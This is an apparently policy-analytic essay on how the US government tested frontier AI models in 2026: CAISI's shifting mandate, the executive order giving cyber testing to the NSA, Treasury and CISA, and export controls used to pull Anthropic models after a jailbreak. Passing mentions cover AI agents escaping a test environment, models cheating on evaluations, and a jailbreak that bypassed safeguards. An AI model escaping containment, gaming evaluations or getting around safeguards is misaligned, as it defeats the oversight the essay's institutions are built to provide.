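China's main AI regulator had legal power first and is only slowly learning to test for dangerous capabilities, whereas the United States started with a testing body. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and has almost no regulatory powers. Companies therefore had little to fear from giving the institute the unreleased models it needed, but it could not require them to do so.

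The institute's duties come from the commerce secretary's directives and from America's AI Action Plan, a White House policy document from the summer of 2025. Because no statute establishes these duties, an administration can change them at any time.

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center was renamed again in autumn 2026, and NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current mandate. The center is supposed to help industry write voluntary standards, sign voluntary testing agreements, lead unclassified evaluations, and compare American models with foreign ones. It also represents the United States abroad against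 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which is an unusual role for a body that looks for faults in that technology.

The center's mandate is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Taken literally, this leaves out dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, though there have been fewer of those since OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. Staff are also to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' models, but the mandate doesn't mention American ones. The researchers seem to interpret the mandate fairly loosely, since they have also written about models that cheat on evaluations.

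The center changed less than Lutnick's language suggested. It kept testing unreleased models, and two people familiar with its work told Transformer in mid-2026 that it was operating much as it had under Biden.

### What a testing agreement provides

The center signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. The change was smaller for the center, because it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased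 models.

Early access is the most valuable thing an agreement provides. Developers frequently supply versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, so testing it without safeguards shows what an attacker could get from it after bypassing them.

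Experts from other agencies can take part through the center's testing taskforce, TRAINS. The agreements also cover tests after release, joint research and work in classified settings. The classified work goes beyond the center's mandate, which is to lead only unclassified evaluations. If the government decides that the important tests must be secret, another agency has a better claim to run them.

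An agreement does not let the center demand a model, delay its release or make a developer repair a flaw. NIST says a test should lead to "voluntary product improvements". *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the administration disclosed neither the terms of the agreements nor any controls it might impose after a bad result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how early a developer must provide access, or whether it may withdraw during a test.

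Developers still have reasons to cooperate. They get a skilled outside test of their product, including checks they could not easily run themselves. In Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Developers may also fear the consequences of refusing. The Brennan Center points out that a company can apparently release a model over the government's objections, but might then face legal and financial trouble. Any such trouble would have to come from another part of the government, because the testing center cannot impose penalties.

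Some of the center's access may depend on its lack of legal power, because a developer might be less willing to remove a model's safeguards for an agency that could fine it over the results. That is a reasonable argument for keeping testers separate from enforcers. But the separation only works if somebody with power uses the testers' results, and there was little sign of this in 2026.

### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

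In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, but he was out within days. Mitchell reports the department's account that it picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also says the White House intervened, four days into Burns's tenure, partly out of hostility toward Anthropic.

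Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Even so, the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model at the time.

The White House version is more convincing because it explains why the department would drop a director it had just chosen, and because the department had an obvious interest in presenting the change as its own decision. If the Post's account is right, though, Commerce had filled a sensitive job without making sure the White House knew the most awkward fact about the candidate. The episode can be explained without a dispute between agencies over authority, since the president's staff disliked the company and did not want one of its former employees in charge.

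The replacement was Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall was in charge when the center announced the three agreements in May, and three days later the announcement disappeared from its website. A source told Axios that staff were told to remove the page but not why (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*). The Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House, as Uren (2026) notes in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order that Trump was planning to sign.

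This looks much more like a fight over turf. The agreements apparently survived, since Rozen reported for Reuters in July that the center was still working with Microsoft and xAI. The White House had objected to the public claim that the center was the government's tester while officials were still arguing over who should have that job. Deleting the page also did little to keep the agreements secret, because NIST had sent out the same text in an email bulletin.

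The center was then ordered to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings, according to Gold. The second restriction probably did more harm, because the center can only make recommendations and needs to be present when other officials decide what to do.

### The order to stop publishing

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 gave the classified test of models' hacking ability to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the center had been told to stop publishing. The instruction was supposed to last while the government carried out the order, and the center could still test models and share the results inside the government. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction, and his office had led much of the order's drafting. Some officials complained that the order gave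 a new group work the center was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story.

There is a reasonable case for removing details from some reports. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability might help an attacker choose a tool, and a published threshold could reveal something about the government's own cyber operations. The case for secrecy is weaker for summaries and for subjects outside cybersecurity.

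Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on different grounds in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about insecure models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd did not object to the NSA's new role. He asked the administration to let both agencies work and to let the center publish as far as possible.

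The pause had at least one exception. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the Journal's story. The administration may have allowed reports that point out weaknesses in Chinese models, but one assessment is weak evidence of such a policy. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and in November ABC News still said the center had stopped publishing its research.

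Publication was also one of the center's few ways to put pressure on anyone. A developer can ignore a private recommendation with few consequences, but a public report of a serious flaw would be harder to ignore because customers and legislators could read it. Without reports, outsiders also have no good way to tell whether the center's testing is getting better or worse.

Events that month showed how little influence its private findings had. When the White House first responded to Anthropic's Mythos model, Politico named seven officials taking part in the discussions, according to Transformer. Two were from the Commerce Department, but neither worked at the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Yet it was the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff who later pressed Commerce to help restore access to the company's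 models.

Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House gave a reason. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only in June, took over as acting head while still running NIST. Commerce promised a new director in the coming weeks, according to Quartz (2026), but in November the center had no permanent one. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, it did not name the center among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

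The center also lost expertise. Transformer had cited Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who led the center's work on AI safety, as an example of its unusually strong technical staff. By the time Gold's report appeared, Christiano was a former adviser to the center. With a staff of about 30, the center can't lose many such experts before there is less reason to listen to it.

Industry pressure is a poor explanation for these setbacks. OpenAI had called for a stronger center days before the publication stop and also urged policymakers to give it more money. Gold found that much of the industry regarded the center as the natural contact for testing and standards. Companies may prefer a tester that cannot punish them, but that would give them a reason to protect the center from the White House. The rapid advance in capability doesn't explain the setbacks either. Mythos made officials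 want more testing, but they responded by limiting the role of the civilian office with the most testing experience.

### A new name and new supervisors

The center got its third name, CAISSI, from a change of vocabulary across the government. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's general page on the technology, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new wording by September 30. Unlike the change in 2025, this one seems not to have changed the center's work. Its website was already describing its subject as "demonstrable risks" in July.

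Who supervises its staff matters more. On October 12 the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises the story. Four weeks later, ABC News carried an Associated Press account, based on two former officials, that described a looser arrangement, with informal reporting to a single White House office. Either the plan had changed or the sources were describing different parts of it.

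Critics quoted in that account see a loss of independence and worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings on matters such as biological weapons, perhaps to please the technology industry. The choice of supervisors gives them some reason to worry. Cairncross helped stop the center's reports. According to Asia Society, Kratsios helped draft the AI Action Plan and has worked mainly on promoting AI, with little sign that governing frontier models had been a priority for him.

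Others think the center could gain prominence and perhaps money. In June its results reached decision-makers late, if at all, and a White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce prompted the move. Staff who work beside the decision-makers can at least speak up before a decision. Money is less certain because Congress sets the center's regular budget. But the center has also received a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, so a willing administration would have some room to help.

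The center had little independence left to lose. The White House had already removed a director, deleted an announcement and silenced the center while it formally belonged to Commerce. The move would still take away some distance between the people who run the tests and the people who have to defend decisions based on them, which is useful when a result is inconvenient. Whether the center gains anything in return depends on whether officials start using its evaluations in release decisions, and there was no public evidence of that by November.

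The story also fits awkwardly with the idea that agencies defend their turf. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the center, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. James Q. Wilson would have expected a secretary to resist such an arrangement. Lutnick may have traded some control for influence over White House policy, or he may have had little choice and later presented a defeat as an invitation. The two anonymous officials each gave an account that flattered their own side, so neither account shows which explanation is right.

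### Nuclear testing at the Energy Department

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, has had a much quieter time. The NNSA and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. Asia Society says the NNSA and the Energy Department are the only parts of the US government that have regularly run classified evaluations of frontier models.

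As part of this work, the NNSA and Anthropic also built classifiers, programs that sort worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. They are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A developer could not easily have built them alone, because judging whether an answer would help a bomb-maker requires knowledge that the government keeps secret.

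That helps explain why nobody has tried very hard to take the job from the NNSA. Nuclear weapons are its core mission, Congress established it by law, and no other civilian agency has comparable knowledge. CAISI's most prominent subject, by contrast, was hacking, where the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director all had older claims. The NNSA also does its testing in secret, so an order to stop publishing would have had little effect on it. And it tests for a narrow danger, which makes the job less attractive to an official who wants to lead on AI.

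None of this gives the NNSA power over a release. Anthropic takes part voluntarily, and neither the NNSA nor CAISI could have blocked one of its models. But the NNSA's place in the government is secure, so it can keep testing.

Some members of Congress have discussed moving the center to the Energy Department, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer. The center might get better facilities and a parent department less focused on promoting business. But the NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons agency, is secure in its role largely because no other agency can claim its subject, while the center would still be testing for cyberattacks, which several agencies regard as their responsibility.

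## The 2026 US executive order and the fight over who tests models

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

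Anthropic was describing its own product, but the software's maintainers had already patched these flaws, which is good evidence that the flaws were real. The company gave the model to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it generally, so that they could repair important software first. By June 2 the organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

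Mythos is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking skill to its strength in coding and reasoning. Officials treated it mainly as a threat to computer networks. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, held an urgent meeting with Wall Street leaders about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Officials could instead have treated Mythos mainly as an AI model that needed testing, which would have pointed to the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI.

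Describing the danger this way gave several more agencies grounds to claim responsibility for it. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) already had duties and contacts in network defence, and the Treasury had a claim because banks were likely targets. None had to show that it was good at testing AI models in general. Andrew Mertha's work on Chinese dams suggested that an agency can gain ground by changing how others understand a risk. Here the developer described the risk, and the agencies benefited. CAISI's mandate also covers cybersecurity, so it still had a claim, but it now had older and more powerful competitors.

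### The competing claims

By May the administration was "sharply split" over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models, as Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in the Washington Post story *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*. One person called the dispute a "knife fight".

The Commerce Department's best argument was that it already had the expert staff and the relationships with industry. Insiders pointed to CAISI's evaluation system and its experts with advanced degrees, according to *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), a summary of the Post's story by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made the center industry's main government contact for testing frontier models, and NIST counts 17 tasks assigned to the center under the AI Action Plan.

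Commerce officials also warned that companies would cooperate less if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The warning about companies is the less convincing of the two, because Anthropic had taken part voluntarily in the Energy Department's Top Secret nuclear tests for two years and the NSA was already testing Mythos.

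The intelligence agencies' strongest argument was that they know things civilians don't. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so it can judge whether a model would help a real attacker do something new. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the agency early access (Defense One, *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026).

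*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (CyberScoop, 2026) quotes a former federal official who said that earlier government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, and that officials now felt ready to test a model on their own. Some intelligence officials also wanted testing to be mandatory. The Post's reporters thought that moving the work away from Commerce, which promotes American industry, could bring closer scrutiny. The bank study by Agarwal and colleagues gives some support to this view, since supervisors concerned about the local economy gave more lenient ratings.

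ONCD proposed a large evaluation center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. ONCD's advantage was its access to the president. Its director, Sean Cairncross, had the trust of Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort* (2026). Frazier (2026) explains in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that this access matters a great deal because Congress gave ONCD many duties but few powers of its own.

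Cairncross had little background in digital security but was heard, while his two predecessors had spent decades in the field and at times struggled to be heard. Four officials and five industry representatives told Politico that they worried about his expertise or his pace. His office sent companies a questionnaire that included the question "What is the most effective role for the government?" Politico's sources put the office's staff at roughly three dozen, down from nearly 100 under Biden. Frazier puts it at 85, but that figure comes from the president's budget and may include unfilled posts.

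Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly, and *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a turf clash. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* credits Bessent with steering the administration away from its hands-off approach. The Treasury argued that an attack on banks or payment systems could do enormous damage, and that it already worked with the institutions that would have to defend themselves. That is a good reason to involve the Treasury in repairing bank software, but a weaker reason to have it design a test for AI models, because the department is new to AI and, as Horizon notes, little about its AI work is public.

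The pro-industry advisers doubted that the government needed a formal testing system. Their most effective spokesman was David Sacks, who had left as the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. Sacks told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, so the country should strengthen its networks rather than worry about American developers, according to Axios. If that forecast was right, blocking an American model would delay attackers only briefly. But early access was meant to help defenders prepare during that time, so the forecast is a better argument against a ban than against a review.

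### From the May draft to the signed order

The White House at first considered something much stricter. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said future models should be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Wiles and Sacks quickly played this down, and Hassett later said nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy to approve AI models.

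ONCD was also working on a framework that would have required the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. When ONCD circulated its first draft of the executive order, other agencies objected to parts that raised privacy or legal problems. Three officials told Politico that these objections effectively killed the draft.

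By May 20, Trump had a version of the order that he planned to sign the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already on their way to Washington, the White House called it off. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared for America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says that Sacks called the president that morning and warned that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites the Post's reporting that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to him. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew beforehand that Trump would postpone the order.

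Trump signed a revised text on June 2. The official version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes only two substantive changes to the May draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces. It cuts the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30. It also changes the list of officials to consult, replacing the director of NIST with the commerce secretary, acting through that director.

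The rest is nearly identical, contrary to some early accounts. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treats the clause ruling out a license as a June addition, but it was already in the May draft. The Next Web reported that the draft gave CAISI a formal mandate, but the leaked text does not mention the center.

Industry pressure explains the shorter window well. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a set of comments on the order from the Center for New American Security (CNAS), reports that some industry officials had called 90 days too onerous. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes the 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about security and those sympathetic to the companies. The new mention of the commerce secretary may be a small concession to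 that department, or lawyers may just have wanted to name the NIST director's superior. The companies' intervention changed how much they were asked to do, but left the NSA, the Treasury and CISA in charge.

A shorter window also means fewer models to test at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which developers released six models in three months. If each had used the full 90 days, the government would have had about six models to test at once. Under a 30-day limit, it would have had about two, but only a third as long to examine each. The Brennan Center points out that testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it, and that repairs take time even when they agree.

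### What the order assigns

Section 3 of the order gave the agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework with developers. The table shows each agency's role. The "secretary of war" in the order is the defense secretary.

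| Official or agency | Benchmark and framework | Decision on what is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury secretary | Co-leads | No stated role |
| NSA director, for the secretary of war | Co-leads | Decides |
| CISA director, for the homeland security secretary | Co-leads | Consulted |
| White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director | Consulted | The cyber director is consulted |
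| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| Commerce secretary, through the NIST director | Consulted | No stated role |
| Director of national intelligence; Energy Department | Not named | Not named |

Other agencies can take part in the benchmark and framework "as appropriate", so the Energy Department could still help. ONCD did not get the intelligence center it had proposed. It has a consultative role, but partly on behalf of Wiles, the chief of staff, and its influence already depended on her trust. CSIS thinks that including Wiles in this part of the order puts political expertise ahead of technical expertise.

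A developer first asks the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These might include a bank or a power company that needs time to repair its systems. The 30 days come before release to these partners, not necessarily before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long these partners may have a model before everyone else.

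The order is slightly ambiguous about what the NSA decides. It directs the agencies to determine the threshold, then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which could mean setting the threshold, judging whether a particular model has passed it, or both. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reads it as a judgement about particular models. On any of these readings, the NSA has the decisive role. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS points out that the order also provides no way to settle a dispute if a developer thinks its model falls below the threshold.

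Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration gave up very little legal power by including this disclaimer. As Just Security's article on the "chokepoint state" argues, it could not have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order invokes none. The disclaimer also covers only Section 3, so it doesn't stop an agency from using powers Congress has granted by statute.

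The Treasury also got the job of leading a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs with companies. CISA would have been a more obvious choice, but Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin did not argue for it. He told a congressional hearing that the biggest threats from AI involved financial gain and that he was comfortable with Bessent's role, according to FedScoop. The president's budget proposed cutting $707 million from CISA, which had already lost many of its staff, so Mullin may have been glad to let another department do the work.

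### The June 5 memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes its aims as faster adoption and better protection against foreign theft and manipulation. It mainly concerns AI that the government itself uses. But the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also gives the security agencies several tasks close to CAISI's:

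- The secretary of war, through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence must write standard methods for testing national security AI.
- The NSA's AI Security Center, the Energy Department and others must form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint exercises in attacking AI systems.
- White House officials must plan more computing power for the security agencies and a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money.

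The first two tasks were due within 120 days, and the plan and a classified annex within 90. The memorandum went to 15 officials, including the Treasury secretary and the head of the federal personnel office, but not to the commerce secretary. Commerce does not run the military or intelligence systems that the memorandum covers, which partly explains the omission. But if the tasks are completed, the security agencies will have testing methods, company contacts and possibly computing power of their own, and will have less need for CAISI's.

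Under the memorandum, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. A developer that offers a model under the voluntary framework may therefore be dealing with an important customer that can end its contracts. Caleb Withers of CNAS expects developers to keep such incentives and penalties in mind.

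### Biological misuse and loss of control

Critics object that cyber agencies produced an order about cyber risk and left out other dangers. The order's text supports this criticism for biological misuse, because a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Uren had warned in May that biological and chemical weapons were not the NSA's speciality and that no single agency had all the expertise needed.

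The benchmark probably measures part of the danger of losing control of a model, because a model needs some hacking skill to break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But it doesn't measure whether a model tends to do such things without being asked. The early-access provision also applies only to models that developers plan to release. James Sanders of CNAS notes that companies use models internally for research too, and that the order could encourage them to keep more models in-house. The June 5 memorandum does require AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it, but only in systems the national security agencies adopt.

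Just Security's article on the "right map" makes the best reply, arguing that a government can most readily build a reliable test for cybersecurity because a model either exploits a real flaw or it doesn't. Testing whether a model would help a novice make a bioweapon is much more contested. That is a good reason to start with hacking, but not to leave out everything else, and the government's tests for nuclear risk show that it can examine other dangers. Defenders could add that the order doesn't limit the government to cyber tests once it has access to a model. CAISI could use the same 30 days to test for biological risk if the developer agreed, but nobody has to do so.

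It is harder to show that the cyber agencies caused the omission. Mythos had frightened officials because it could hack, and Commerce might well have written an equally narrow order that month. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and "an emerging attack vector", a view that any agency could have taken after April. But ONCD, which led much of the drafting, exists to coordinate cyber policy, and James Q. Wilson would have expected it to avoid unfamiliar subjects. If CAISI had been a co-leader, at least one agency in charge would have had a mandate to ask about biological and chemical weapons.

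### Classified tests and outside checks

Testers often keep their questions secret so that developers can't train models to pass. But they routinely publish their methods and results, including for cyber risks, and Sanders calls a classified benchmarking process unusual. Classification also means officials don't have to disclose whether the threshold is fixed or rises as technology improves. This choice is important because a fixed threshold would cover a growing share of models, while a rising one would cover only the most advanced.

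That discretion could be worth a lot of money to the companies involved. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that officials could use an opaque benchmark and the choice of trusted partners to favor some companies over others, though they think the order's benefits outweigh this risk. Görgen contrasts the intelligence agencies with the Food and Drug Administration, whose evaluations are public and whose decisions companies can challenge in court. Intelligence agencies answer mainly to congressional committees that also work largely in secret. Daniel Remler of CNAS says that putting an intelligence agency in this position may worry allies who are considering American technology.

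The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so outsiders may see some of them. There are strong reasons to keep some of the material secret. A test that uses unpatched flaws would help attackers if it leaked, and the NSA can't publish what it knows about foreign hackers without revealing how it found out. But these reasons don't justify hiding how many models the government has tested, how long the tests took, or which broad skills the threshold measures.

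An August letter from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quotes a finding by CAISI and Britain's AISI that the safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3 "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". Testers can safely disclose this much because it warns potential users without giving attackers instructions. Outsiders also need such findings to compare the NSA's results with those of other testers and see who misses more.

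Much of this criticism would be weaker if CAISI and the intelligence agencies divided the work. Himes wanted early access for the NSA but also a role for Commerce. Uren thought the intelligence agencies should contribute their expertise without controlling the assessment. CAISI could run the unclassified tests, publish what is safe to publish and deal with the developers, while the NSA examined how a model might be used in a real attack. The two already work together, including on the NIST testing taskforce.

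The order permits this division of labour but does not provide for it. It never mentions CAISI, as Axios noted, and it gives the center's parent department no stated role in deciding which models are covered. Remler calls CAISI's absence from the leadership "a mystery", but competition for turf between the agencies would help explain it. The Treasury became a co-leader with no public record of testing AI models, while the far more experienced CAISI did not, which is the outcome one would expect from such a contest based on Finke's study of the European Commission.

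## Who decides whether a US model is released

Executive Order 14409 disclaims any power to license AI models. Yet within four weeks of its signing, the Trump administration had forced two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. Neither intervention used the order's review process, which officials were still designing. The commerce secretary used an export law in Anthropic's case, and two White House offices made the request to OpenAI.

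### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak that bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 in a call with White House officials about another matter. They told him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

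On June 12 the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on President Trump's instructions, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tell him a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 pm, according to a company statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Anthropic now needed a license before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei realised this would take the models offline and called back, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

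Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department fairly regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had not previously used one to cover every foreigner.

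The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

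Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its source code or weights, as controlled technology. Its export-control bureau, BIS, had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving customers remote access to software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now. The military-intelligence regulation covers particular countries, but the letter applied it everywhere.

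Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. But Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic took the models down by 10 pm that evening, long before a court could rule.

Commerce could also use the power quickly because it needed nobody else's agreement. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter.

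### Why the administration acted

The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. In public, officials talked mostly about the jailbreak. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. But the letter came only about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent, so any tests of Amazon's finding must have been hurried.

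The jailbreak alone is a weak reason for a step as drastic as withdrawing Fable. Anthropic found that eight other models, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the only attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but cybersecurity experts also wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. If they were right, withdrawing Fable took little capability away from attackers.

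Officials had been worrying about China for longer. In the spring the administration approved a list of 111 organisations to get access to the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls at that point. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off the firm without any such threat.

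The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, so the jailbreak probably gave the agency's supporters a chance to do what they already wanted. The NSA could not impose the controls itself and needed the Commerce Department, its opponent in the fight over who should test models, to do it.

Hostility toward Anthropic may have made the decision easier. One official told Axios "They screwed us" and said the company had released Fable knowing a jailbreak was possible. The Trump adviser David Sacks alleged that Amodei had refused to fix the problem, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source close to Anthropic denied this. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. If so, one part of the government approved the release and another blocked the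 model three days after it came out.

### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. A US official told Axios that the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, judged the company's first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

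On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos. Agency heads gradually approved the changes to the models. In a letter dated June 30, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day.

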